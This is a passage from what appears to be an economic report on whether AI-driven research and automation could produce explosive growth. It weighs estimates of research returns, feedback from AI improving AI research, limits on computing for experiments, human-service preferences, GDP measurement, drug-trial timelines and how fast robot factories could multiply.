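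Growth could be much faster in the short run. Suppose that technology has been improving by 1% a year and research effort suddenly rises a hundredfold. If nobody duplicates anyone else's work (λ = 1), technology triples in ten years, an average of about 12% a year. If duplication is so common that a hundredfold effort speeds up discovery only tenfold at first (λ = 0.5), technology improves by about 80% over the decade, or 6% a year. In both cases, the growth rate falls to between 3% and 4% a year by the end of the decade and keeps falling. These figures also assume that experiments increase a hundredfold and that the economy adopts every new idea immediately. Those assumptions are unrealistic at least in medicine, where a drug trial can need 52 weeks and several hundred patients.

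### How sensitive the result is

The value of *r* comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared the growth of technology with the growth of research effort. It found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, according to an earlier draft of the paper, the progress each researcher produces fell by 5.3% a year between 1930 and 2015, so the country had to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

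The same draft puts *r* for the whole economy at about 0.29, close to the later 0.32. With *a* at 0.35, growth would accelerate only if *r* were above 0.65, about twice either estimate. But *r* varies widely between fields. The draft's figures imply 0.14 to 0.22 for corn yields and about 5 for computer chips. Chips have improved quickly, and each percentage increase in research effort has produced an unusually large improvement. Chip research looks unproductive only because companies have increased it so quickly.

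Data on individual companies also give higher values. When a company's ideas are measured by its sales, *r* is about 0.9, and adding 0.35 gives 1.25, which is enough for growth to accelerate. When they are measured by its number of employees, *r* is about 0.56 and the sum is 0.91. These numbers probably overstate what research does for a whole economy, because a company can grow by taking customers from a rival and because the sample left out decades in which a company shrank. The value of 0.32 is not fixed, but the company data are not a good reason to triple it.

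Falling hardware prices would help more. If a dollar buys 20% more computation every year and research needs only computation, research effort grows 20% a year faster than the research budget. Long-run growth in this model then rises from zero to about 19% a year, even with a constant workforce. If hardware improved by 31% a year, growth would reach 30%, although *a* + *r* would still be only 0.67. But somebody has to design the cheaper chips and build the factories to make them, and cheaper chips would do little for research that depends on mice, patients or field trials.

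### What the new ideas improve

Multiplying output by *A* assumes that a new idea makes people and machines more productive by the same percentage. The assumption matters when tasks are poor substitutes for one another (σ below 1). In the earlier economy, people keep a tenth of tasks, σ is 0.5, and abundant machines have brought output close to its ceiling. An invention that made every machine ten times as productive would then add almost nothing, while one that let people do twice as much of their remaining work would double output.

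A hospital short of nurses would gain little from a machine that packs pills faster. A dressing that needs changing half as often would free up hours of nursing, and a cure for lung scarring would help even more, because it would remove the need for some nursing altogether.

Near the ceiling, *a* is close to zero, so growth can accelerate through this simple loop only if *r* exceeds 1 when it counts only the ideas that improve people's work. That is hard to achieve, because some of this work, such as performing Baumol's horn quintet, may hardly improve at all. But scarce nurses would be expensive, so hospitals would pay well for anything that saved nurses' time, and companies would have good reason to assign their AI researchers to the problem.

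Competition could also push research toward smaller advances. *Bridging Distant Ideas* presents a model in which AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields, which is risky but occasionally produces something radical. Rivals can do this more easily too, so an inventor has less time to profit before somebody overtakes them. Once AI does enough of the research, companies may settle for safer, smaller improvements. Growth of knowledge can then slow down, though more frequent innovations can also make up for their smaller size. The paper cites evidence that natural scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics has narrowed by almost 5%. The narrowing is small, and the difference in output may arise because more productive scientists adopt AI sooner. Progress also may not rise in proportion to the number of papers.

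### When AI research improves AI

A single *r* for the whole economy leaves out how research and automation in one sector can make research in others more productive. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these effects in a network of sectors. In the model, better AI speeds up research across sectors, including AI research itself, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

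A much simpler example than theirs, with only two kinds of research, shows how the loops reinforce each other. AI research makes machine researchers more productive, with returns *r*(AI). All other research raises *A*, with returns *r* as before. If output rises by 1%, both research budgets rise by 1%. The extra AI research makes the machine researchers *r*(AI) percent better, which increases research effort again, which improves them further. As long as *r*(AI) is below 1, these additions shrink, and research effort ends up 1/(1 − *r*(AI)) percent higher. The condition for accelerating growth becomes

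*a* + *r*/(1 − *r*(AI)) > 1.

With *a* at 0.35 and *r* at 0.32, growth accelerates once *r*(AI) exceeds 0.51, even if people still do all the production work they do today. If *a* were zero, the threshold would be 0.68. If *r*(AI) exceeded 1, AI research would accelerate even without any growth in the rest of the economy.

Published estimates of the returns to software research mostly lie above these thresholds, so the simple *a* + *r* test could easily give the wrong answer. However, the example generously assumes that better AI software raises research effort by the same percentage in every field, even though biologists, for instance, must wait for cells to grow. It also keeps *a* and *r* constant, although with σ below 1 both could fall as machines became abundant.

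In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, with only 5% automation in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years, meaning that output becomes infinite in a finite time. No real economy can do that, so the result is best read as growth speeding up until something outside the model stops it. They also find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if machines take over tasks fast enough.

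Because of that last condition, the objection about missing skills still has considerable force. An AI that could do research but never learned to do other work would leave a fixed set of tasks to people, and the ceiling on output would return. The model counts much more strongly against the idea that machines must do nearly everything before growth can take off. Nobody has settled whether the real economy meets the model's condition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists estimating a condition of this kind, with economic feedback included, as future work.

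Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* separates three loops that could keep AI progress accelerating. It estimates, based on judgment rather than measurement, that better software has about a 50% chance of being enough by itself, better chip designs about 65%, and producing more chips about 80%. Producing more chips needs the most help from people, because it means building factories, running them and supplying them with power. Better software needs the least, which is why so much of the argument about research-capable AI concerns software.

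### Could software research accelerate by itself?

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of human researchers. In simpler models, research is a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli points out that, on that assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

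Tadepalli's model instead divides AI research into tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. It separates *capability*, the share of these tasks that AI can do, from *efficiency*, how much work AI gets out of each unit of computing on the tasks it can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks. Progress therefore keeps accelerating only if both kinds of improvement have returns above 1, meaning that each doubling of total research effort more than doubles what that kind of improvement makes possible.

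Tadepalli estimates the returns to efficiency by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Each year, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 2.5, while the staff of leading AI companies has grown by a factor of about 2.4. This gives returns of 1.07, which is barely enough.

Tadepalli measures AI capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software. Tadepalli estimates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. The resulting returns are 3.45. AI never takes over every research task in this model, but people's share shrinks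 so fast that the remaining human work need not prevent an explosion.

Both estimates are very uncertain. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases, though Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases, and its growth rate mattered more than all other inputs combined. An explosion never happened with the slowest fifth of values for that rate, but happened 85% of the time with the fastest fifth.

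The capability estimate may be less reliable than it looks because it assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. But on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, vague instructions seemed to cause AI more trouble than length did. If the last human tasks in AI research are hard because nobody can specify them, such as deciding which problem to work on, extending AI's time horizon might not automate them as fast as Tadepalli assumes.

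### The supply of computing for experiments

Tadepalli counts the computing that runs AI researchers but not the computing that their experiments use. Erdil and Barnett, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, consider the need for computing for experiments the main obstacle to a software explosion. They had earlier concluded that such an explosion was about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. But of the fields they examined, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing for experiments and the fastest software progress, each by a factor of three to four a year. They suspect that the two are related.

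If thinking and experiments are poor substitutes, a million AI researchers would soon be idle without computing power for their experiments. Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate of how well one replaces the other in AI research. They borrow a figure of 0.7 from an estimate for labor and capital in US manufacturing, and say that even this would stop a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. However, manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research.

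Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* makes a similar case. It quotes a Google DeepMind researcher's guess that the company's Gemini program would go perhaps five times faster with ten times as much computing. By that guess, 1% more computing would speed up research by about 0.7%. If doubling both computing and thinking doubles the pace of research, 1% more thinking would speed it up by only about 0.3%.

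That would make a large difference to the two-sector example. If thinking has a weight of 0.3 in all research and the cost of experiments doesn't fall, the threshold for *r*(AI) rises from 0.51 to about 1.7. With a weight of one half, it is 1.02. The central estimates that Tadepalli collects for particular kinds of software run from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, so most would exceed 1.02 and only the highest would exceed 1.7. The answer clearly depends on how much research speeds up when thinking becomes abundant and experiments do not, and one researcher's offhand guess is not enough to settle it.

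AI could also make better use of the experiments it has. Inference Magazine argues that if an AI researcher's ideas are no better than those of the best people, a company short of computing should use its chips for experiments instead of running any copies of the AI. On the eight small tasks in TasteVal, however, Claude Opus 5.5 got more than twice as much out of its computing as the best human attempts. If that holds for large projects, running such a researcher is worthwhile even though it leaves less computing for experiments. It is uncertain how far this could go, since even an AI that judged experiments perfectly would have to run some of them.

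Erdil and Barnett also pointed out in 2025 that programmers had automated much of the coding in research without any dramatic acceleration. That evidence is now dated, since METR estimates that Anthropic's AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. This speedup is more than marginal, though well short of an explosion.

Even a software explosion would add little to output by itself, as the earlier example of unlimited software showed. Most of the gain would have to come from better AI doing research in medicine, energy, construction and other fields, or learning to do the other work in those fields.

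### How much research has contributed to growth

Research might matter less to growth than these models assume. According to Erdil and Barnett, research and development explains only about 20% of the growth in US labor productivity, or output per hour of work, since 1988. Their calculation goes as follows:

- Labor productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, of which growth in total factor productivity contributed about 0.8 points.
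- The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 points to research that private companies financed.
- Another study credits publicly funded research with about a quarter of TFP growth, which adds a further 0.2 points.

So research accounts for 0.4 of the 1.9 points. More equipment per worker accounts for about half of productivity growth, and better management, learning by doing and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest. Erdil and Barnett add that the United States spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor. Automating work across the economy would therefore be worth far more than automating research.

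The standard view among growth theorists is that companies keep buying equipment largely because new technology keeps making it worth buying. Without better technology, diminishing returns would eventually stop the extra investment. If *a* is 0.35 and we count the investment that new ideas make worthwhile as part of research's contribution, that contribution rises from 0.4 points to about 0.6, or roughly a third of productivity growth. Some of the other items also depend on research, because knowledge cannot spread until somebody has discovered it.

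Research's past contribution to growth also reflects how little research people could do. Machines might increase research effort a hundredfold, so the important question is how output would respond to such an increase. Erdil and Barnett anticipate this argument, noting that even if research drove all TFP growth, as Bloom and colleagues assume, a 1% rise in research spending would raise output by about 0.3%, half as much as a 1% rise in labor would.

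That comparison is a good argument for automating all work, if AI can do it. One of the two, replying to a reader of the LessWrong copy of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, expected AI to eventually match or surpass people in virtually every domain. But companies could not automate all work with an AI that can do research and little else. Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology that fully automated research, and did nothing else, would still probably add at least a few percentage points a year to economic growth.

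The simple model gives a similar answer. Suppose research effort rises a hundredfold and the economy gradually adds equipment to match its better technology. With *r* at 0.32, output eventually rises almost tenfold. If research explains only half of TFP growth, as Erdil and Barnett calculate, *r* might be nearer 0.16, and output would rise about threefold. Spread over thirty years, these gains would add about 8 and 4 percentage points to annual growth, which would be extraordinary by modern standards but still far below 30%. Stronger feedback from AI research could raise these figures, and slow experiments could lower them.

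Some economists doubt that a shortage of ideas is holding back growth. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* applies this to AI, arguing that even millions of new geniuses might not bring a productivity boom if researchers' efficiency was never the bottleneck. One possible bottleneck is that the best companies' ideas now spread to other companies more slowly. If so, an AI that could design a better factory but could not persuade a cautious owner to build it, or retrain the staff to run it, might add less to growth than estimates of *r* imply.

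## Which human roles growth could do without

If all hotel receptionists stopped work tomorrow, it would mostly inconvenience travelers, but if everyone who repairs power lines stopped, much of the economy would soon stop too. An AI's inability to greet guests might therefore hold back growth much less than an inability to repair power lines. Explosive growth might need machines to take over only some of the jobs that premise 2 covers.

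### Work the economy can leave behind

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) divides all work into two kinds. Work is a *bottleneck* if output cannot keep growing unless the economy does ever more of that work or its value rises without limit. Examples include producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, maintaining infrastructure, delivering goods and advancing science. Work is *supplementary* if output can grow without limit while the amount of that work stays fixed and its value stays bounded. Examples include hospitality, crafts, design, customer support and the work of judges. Restrepo offers these examples only as illustrations, since the boundary depends on what people will want in the future.

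Restrepo's bottlenecks include more than essential tasks, which are those whose limited supply caps total output. With σ = 2, no single task can cap output. But if the economy grew a hundredfold while the number of haircuts stayed the same, a haircut would still become ten times as expensive relative to other goods under the formula used earlier. Every task in that formula is a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense, whatever the value of σ. Work is supplementary only if there is a price at which people would rather go without it.

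Restrepo's two main assumptions are that computing power keeps growing without limit and that machines can do every kind of work if they use enough of it. For physical work, he counts energy and equipment as part of computing power. He applies the second assumption even to therapy and medicine, arguing that enough computing power could make up for the lack of a human touch. He suggests that few parents would refuse a far better AI doctor for their sick child because it wasn't human.

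Under these assumptions, machines eventually take over all bottleneck work, because otherwise its price would rise until a machine was worth using. They may never take over some supplementary work. Once machines do all the bottleneck work, output grows at the same rate as computing power, and people's work adds only as much output as the computing power it saves could produce.

For example, suppose the computing needed to do an hour of an electrician's work could otherwise produce $50 worth of goods. The electrician then earns $50 an hour, however rich the economy becomes, because at any higher wage the machine would be cheaper. If a waiter's work would cost $80 an hour to replicate but diners value it at only $20, the waiter keeps the job and earns $20 an hour.

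Wages are therefore capped while output keeps growing, so labor's share of income falls toward zero. Once the economy has 99 times the computing needed to replicate everyone's work, labor's share is at most 1%. Restrepo also finds that total wages end up at least as high as in an economy without AI, because workers could otherwise leave and together produce what they used to. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, consider this much less certain. Workers who left might have to compete with machines for scarce materials, and Restrepo's comparison is with an economy that has no automation, rather than with today's.

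If machines also do the research, output grows faster than computing power. With returns to research of 0.32, output grows 1.32 times as fast as computing power, so computing growth of about 23% a year would produce explosive growth. Growth does not accelerate in this model, because Restrepo assumes computing grows at a steady rate instead of letting the economy buy more of it as output rises.

Restrepo's model gives only limited support to the view that research-capable AI would cause explosive growth. The model assumes that machines can do every job, so people keep some jobs only because automating them isn't worthwhile. But many of his bottlenecks, such as maintaining infrastructure and building shelter, require physical skills that a research-capable AI might lack.

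But Thompson and colleagues show that his first assumption is stronger than growth requires. They argue that no machine can replace an athlete, because spectators want to see a human struggle and win, but that the economy could grow without more athletes. Growth requires only that machines can do some set of tasks that is enough, by itself, for output to grow without limit.

### Getting rid of a task instead of automating it

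Engineers can sometimes make a task unnecessary, so that no machine has to learn it. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, one huge engine in a steam-powered factory turned a steel shaft that ran the length of the building. Belts carried the power from the shaft to the machines, as History News Network describes. Putting a small electric motor on each machine eliminated the shafts and belts, along with the work of maintaining them, such as greasing the shafts.

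The new design also let owners arrange machines to suit the work. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concluded that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output from each unit of equipment and labor. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attributed a surge in US manufacturing productivity after the First World War to factories organized around electric power. Electric motors first drove factory machines in the early 1880s, but in 1900 they still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories.

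AI can also change a whole system without taking over people's tasks one by one. *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Aggregate Growth Prospects* (2021) gives the example of systems that match consumers with products, which had already helped to bring in hundreds of billions of dollars.

By contrast, speeding up one task in an unchanged job may achieve little. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas points out that a developer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for reviews and attend meetings. If coding takes up 40% of the week, doubling its speed raises the developer's output by only 25%. A company that reorganized its work to need half as many meetings and reviews could gain much more.

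Redesign works best when people can start from scratch. A builder could run the wiring of a new house through open channels that a simple robot can reach, but an old kitchen would still need an electrician. If builders replaced 1% of homes each year, over 80% of today's homes would still be standing in 20 years. Some work can't be redesigned even from scratch, because nobody can change a patient's body to make nursing easier or remove the musicians from a concert.

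Where factories, homes and hospitals can be redesigned, a list of what people do today overstates the skills machines need. But rebuilding these places takes a great deal of physical work, which people would have to do until robots could.

### Karnofsky's small loop

Karnofsky worries about the missing 1%, but suggests that fully automating a fairly small set of activities might be enough. AI systems would develop increasingly efficient computers, solar panels, and robots for mining and manufacturing, and perhaps space probes that could build more computers where energy and metal are plentiful. The robots would mine metal and make solar panels, the panels would power computers, and the computers would run more robots. Energy, materials and computing power could grow explosively while people still ran schools and restaurants.

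Growth theory supports the logic. Rebelo (1990), in *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth*, showed that growth can continue forever if the economy has a "core" of capital goods whose production doesn't depend, even indirectly, on anything in fixed supply. Fixed resources used elsewhere in the economy, such as land, then affect how rich it is but not how fast it grows. Human labor could be one of those resources. But the condition is strict. If the core includes solar panels, and making them requires a machine that only a person can repair, then the core depends on human labor.

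Even if the core were fully automated, consumption would grow more slowly than the stock of machines. In Rebelo's model, consumer goods need both capital and the fixed resource. If the stock of machines grew by 30% a year and 1% more machines raised the output of consumer goods by 0.35%, consumption would grow by a little under 10% a year. This assumes that σ is 1. If σ were lower, consumption would approach a ceiling even as the stock of machines kept growing.

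The loop would also involve more industries than Karnofsky's short list suggests. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 analysis that grew out of a project he started, traces what each US industry buys from the others to find which mix of industries could reproduce itself fastest. It assumes that machines do all the work. In that mix, construction would rise from 4.7% of the economy to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Together with metals, metal products, vehicles and electronics, these sectors would grow from about a tenth of output to more than 60%.

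Each part of the loop would need different skills:

- **Computers.** A research-capable AI could design the chips and plan the data center, but somebody has to build it. Electrical work makes up an estimated 45% to 70% of the cost of constructing a data center, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*. Construction workers at these sites earn about 32% more than those elsewhere, and the United States will need roughly 300,000 additional electricians over the next decade, besides replacing 200,000 who are expected to retire.
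- **Solar panels.** Panel factories are predictable, which suits robots. A solar farm is also fairly easy to automate, because it involves installing thousands of identical panels on open ground. Connecting it to the grid is less repetitive, and the owner still needs land and permits.
- **Mines.** Machines can drill and haul, but they break down in dirty, cramped places that nobody designed for repair robots. A mine also needs the consent of a government and often has to deal with angry neighbors.
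- **Robots that make robots.** Assembly lines suit machines well, but as in the automated laboratories, somebody has to clear jams and replace worn parts.
- **Space probes.** There are no neighbors to persuade in space, but there are also no people to call when something breaks. A single missing repair skill could stop the whole project.

The work should be easier to check than work in much of the economy. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats human checking as the limit on growth, but an electricity meter can show whether a solar panel works. Checking whether a new mine is safe is harder.

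The loop could therefore do without nurses, teachers and musicians, and largely without waiters. It would still need permission to build, along with the skills to work dexterously in unfamiliar places and see a long construction project through. Those skills are a far weaker requirement than premise 2, since a robot that could repair any mining machine would not have to comfort a patient. But research-capable AI would not meet even this requirement unless it could also control very capable robots.

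The loop could expand for a while even if it still relied on human workers. If its main industries employ about a tenth of all workers and always need the same labor per unit of output, they could grow tenfold before employing every worker. They would be competing with hospitals and schools for staff well before that. But if AI halved the labor needed per unit each time output doubled, the loop would never need more people than it has now. Continuing automation would again matter more than whether machines could do everything at the start.

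Karnofsky concedes that he hasn't convincingly shown that AI could avoid such bottlenecks. Chips might be another bottleneck. Readers of the LessWrong copy of *The AI Industrial Explosion* disagreed about whether chip production, which is complex and has long lead times, could double every year. How quickly factories and robots could multiply is a separate question from which skills they need.

Another of these readers wondered who would buy so much output, since nobody wants a new car every other day. One answer was that governments and companies could spend almost unlimited resources on an arms race. The loop could also make more computers for AI research. But ordinary consumers might want far less than it could supply.

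### The preference for human service

People still pay to watch human chess players, although computers play better. Erdil and Besiroglu consider it "very unlikely" that such preferences for humans would prevent explosive growth. They suggest that people would insist on a human for 5% to 10% of current tasks, and they assume that σ is 0.7. If everybody whose job was automated moved into the remaining work, unlimited machine output would then raise total output about 2,000-fold to 20,000-fold. Even if nobody moved, the formula used earlier gives a rise of more than 200-fold.

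These figures rest on judgment, and they assume that σ stays the same as people get richer. People might instead get tired of what machines can make. Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, gives an example in which a person's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*)),

where *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* the quantity of services that only people can provide. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction, but human services can never provide more than 1. The example therefore gives people only a mild liking for human service.

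Suppose that *L* stays at 1 while machines produce more and more. Prices reflect how much satisfaction one more unit would bring, which gives these shares of spending:

| Machine-made goods (*K*) | Spending on human services |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

At the bottom of the table, people still get most of their satisfaction from machine-made goods. But these goods are so plentiful that one more is worth almost nothing, while another concert is worth as much as before. Nearly all income therefore goes to human performers. Restrepo gets the opposite result because, in his model, enough computing power can replace a performer, which caps the performer's wage.

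Trammell does not expect the real economy to follow his example, because machines would also invent new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, not foreseeing cars and smartphones, might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend nearly all their money on songs. Time is also scarce, so going to a human concert, however cheap, means giving up something else that evening, and machine-made entertainment might become much better. He expects the preference for human service to slow the fall in labor's share of income but not to reverse it.

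The evidence from past spending is mixed. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up only about 1.1% of US output, even though Americans are far richer than their great-grandparents. But as Thompson and colleagues note, people shift their spending toward health care, education and entertainment as their incomes rise. Restrepo's model excludes this shift. Mookherjee and Ray (2022), in *Growth, Automation and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, likewise assume that demand does not favor particular goods as people get richer, which is one of their conditions for sustained growth with a falling labor share. It is hard to know how much of the new spending on health care and education is for human company, and how much is for treatment and teaching that a machine could provide, while people still do most of the work.

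### Would GDP show the expansion?

Real gross domestic product, or GDP, measures a country's output adjusted for inflation. Statisticians in the United States and many other countries calculate its growth by weighting the growth in each good's quantity by the good's recent share of spending. A good whose price falls sharply can therefore lose weight even as its quantity grows rapidly.

In Trammell's example, raising *K* from 1 to 5 makes measured output 3.7 times as high. Doubling *K* to 10 adds only 13%, and doubling it again to 20 adds about 0.1%. Measured output never exceeds about 4.2 times its starting level, however much machines produce, though new inventions would raise that limit. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gave a rise of more than 200-fold with a similar share of human work at the start, so the result depends heavily on how quickly people lose interest in additional machine-made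 goods.

Karnofsky's loop could run into the same problem. Suppose its industries make up a tenth of the economy and grow by 30% a year, while everything else grows by 2%. Measured growth is then 4.8%, and it stays there if prices in the loop fall just fast enough to keep its share of spending at a tenth, which is roughly what happens to capital goods in Rebelo's model. If consumption also grew by nearly 10% a year, as in the earlier example, measured growth would be about 12%. If the loop's share fell to 2% and the rest of the economy still grew by 2%, measured growth would be only 2.6%. Computers have already lost some of their share of income this way.

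None of this would be a statistical error, because accurate GDP figures can still leave out much of what matters. Ruan (2026) notes in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that a plentiful digital good can sell for almost nothing and still benefit people enormously. Erdil and Besiroglu discuss actual measurement errors separately and think they are unlikely to hide explosive growth. Official estimates have generally not been biased in one direction, and even counting free online content would have added only about 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth between 1995 and 2014.

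Davidson, and Erdil and Besiroglu, define explosive growth in terms of measured output, whereas Karnofsky's loop concerns energy, materials and computing power. A loop that grew 30% a year but stayed at a tenth of the economy would expand a hundredfold in about 18 years, while GDP growth might never reach 5%. The forecast of explosive growth would then be wrong, but whoever controlled the loop could have a hundred times as much energy and computing power, or a vast number of weapons.

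## Whether AI research could supply the missing skills

An AI that cannot rewire a kitchen might still invent a robot that can. Inference Magazine attributes this expectation to people at the leading AI companies, who think that AI will become far better than humans at research and then work out how to build robots that perform as well as people do. The argument has four steps:

1. Each missing skill is a technical problem.
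2. Research solves technical problems.
3. AI can supply far more research than people can.
4. Machines will therefore soon have every skill, at no more than the cost of a human worker.

The examples of the judge and the robot nurse showed that not every gap is a technical problem, but missing physical skills plausibly are. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that adequate robot bodies already exist and lack only a competent controller. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated through machines. Amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, which is two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch. If people can do skilled work with such crude tools, good enough software should be able to as well, and improving AI software is what an AI researcher does.

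However, Binder starts from an AI that can do every remote job, including animation and mechanical engineering, which he thinks already require spatial reasoning and real-time control. AI that can do research might not have those abilities. The amputees and surgeons had also spent their whole lives handling objects, experience that the software lacks. So research can probably solve the problem of dexterity, but we can't tell from this how long it would take.

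### From a molecule to a medicine

Rentosertib, the lung drug from the start of the report, shows how much work can remain before an idea can be used. AI identified both the protein that the drug blocks and the molecule that blocks it, according to Insilico Medicine. The company then had to find out what the molecule did in people. In a Phase IIa trial, patients who took 60 mg once a day could breathe out 98.4 ml more air on average after 12 weeks than at the start. The placebo group lost 20.3 ml on average, but the 95% interval for that group ranged from a loss of 116.1 ml to a gain of 75.6 ml, according to the medical outlet AJMC. The investigators asked for longer trials with more patients. A cleverer scientist with the same measurements would have needed much the same trials, because the uncertainty came from having too few patients and too little time.

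The results appeared in June 2025, and the first Phase III patient took the drug 15 months later. The new trial measures how fast patients' lung capacity declines over a year and how long their disease takes to worsen, according to the Chinese outlet JRJ (2026). The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, according to Insilico Medicine. The company's chief executive said that if the drug outperforms standard care and changes the course of the disease, it will be the first of its kind (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

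Suppose getting a drug approved takes three and a half years, including a trial in which each patient takes the drug for one year. If AI made everything else instantaneous, including recruitment, analysis and official review, approval would still take a year. AI therefore couldn't speed up approval more than 3.5-fold unless regulators accepted a shorter trial.

More research could still bring more drugs. Companies could test 100 candidates at once in the time it takes to test one. But 100 trials of this size would need 32,000 patients, as well as doctors and nurses to look after them, and the AI cannot do these people's work.

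### From a design to a robot electrician

Robots should be quicker to test than drugs. Testing whether a robot electrician has left a socket working takes minutes, and engineers can run many robots at once. To be 95% confident that a robot causes fewer than one serious accident per million hours, a regulator would need about three million hours of operation without a serious accident. If each robot worked 20 hours a day, 10,000 robots would reach that total in 15 days, while a single robot would need about 400 years.

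Some faults take longer to appear. A loose connection might start a fire only after five years, and running more robots does not shorten that wait. Engineers can age the wiring artificially with heat and vibration, but they then have to show that the test predicts what happens in real houses. Inference Magazine expects how fast people can run experiments to be the main limit on automated research in robotics, chips and medicine.

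A lack of training data is another obstacle. In a 2023 debate, *The Great Inflection?*, the economist Matt Clancy argued that many jobs leave few records from which a machine could learn. An AI with a robot body might have to learn such a job at the pace of a human apprentice, because the work produces data only that fast. But a thousand robots could collect as many hours of practice in one working day as an apprentice does in four years, and then share what they had learned. Those hours would not be quite equivalent, because one day is too short to see whether a repair lasts. Someone would also have to build the robots, and people would have to let them work in their homes before they were good at the job.

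Governments could restrict AI and robots. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the profits from allowing AI would be enormous. They point out that England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, yet people smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers until Parliament gave up in the 1840s. Binder expects robot factories to move to whichever state or country permits them. This is a good argument about factories, but it is weaker for nursing and house wiring, which have to be done where the patient or the house is.

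The price of robots would probably not keep firms from buying them for long, because few investments pay for themselves as quickly. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. If it worked at a third of human speed for 20 hours a day, it would take about five months, leaving out electricity, computing and repairs.

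Even so, profitable technologies can spread slowly. Inference Magazine notes that electric lighting and personal computers each took about 30 years to reach half of households. Binder expects a delay of a few years at most, because an AI worker would fit into a firm much as a new employee does, with less need to reorganize the firm around it. That seems right for software, but a robot also needs somewhere to charge, spare parts, insurance and repairs.

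### How fast robots and factories could multiply

Even perfect robot electricians would do little for growth until there were millions of them. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) divide AI-driven industrial growth into three phases. In the first, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers. With today's physical technology and AI doing all the thinking, they estimate that robots and their factories could double in number about once a year. In the last phase, tiny machines would build things atom by atom and multiply much faster.

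The first phase matters for the objection about skills because it needs no robots. An AI watching through a camera could tell a novice which cable to cut, so the novice could do some of an electrician's work after far less training. This could relieve a shortage of electricians well before robots could do the work, though the number of people available for physical work would still be fixed.

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for weekly doubling in the last phase. At that pace, a hundredfold expansion would take less than seven weeks. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that cities and other built-up land could expand roughly a hundredfold and energy use about a thousandfold, so these limits would soon start to matter. Nobody has built the machines, so the yearly doubling deserves more attention.

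Binder applies the method of *The AI Industrial Explosion* to data on what 402 US industries bought from one another in 2017 and gets a similar figure. He assumes full automation but no new technology. The estimates are for physical output, which could grow much faster than GDP.

| Case | Time to double |
|---|---|
| Nearly everything goes into expansion | About 1 year |
| The same, with construction delays | Well under 2 years |
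| Half of output goes to consumers | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 |
| First doubling of the whole economy, starting from today's factories | Several years |

Doubling in a year means growth of 100%. The best precedent Erdil and Besiroglu cite is China, which grew about 10% a year for long periods and about 15% at its peak. Binder says growth has been so much slower than doubling because countries today consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. If factories could also make their own workers, reinvesting far more would be profitable.

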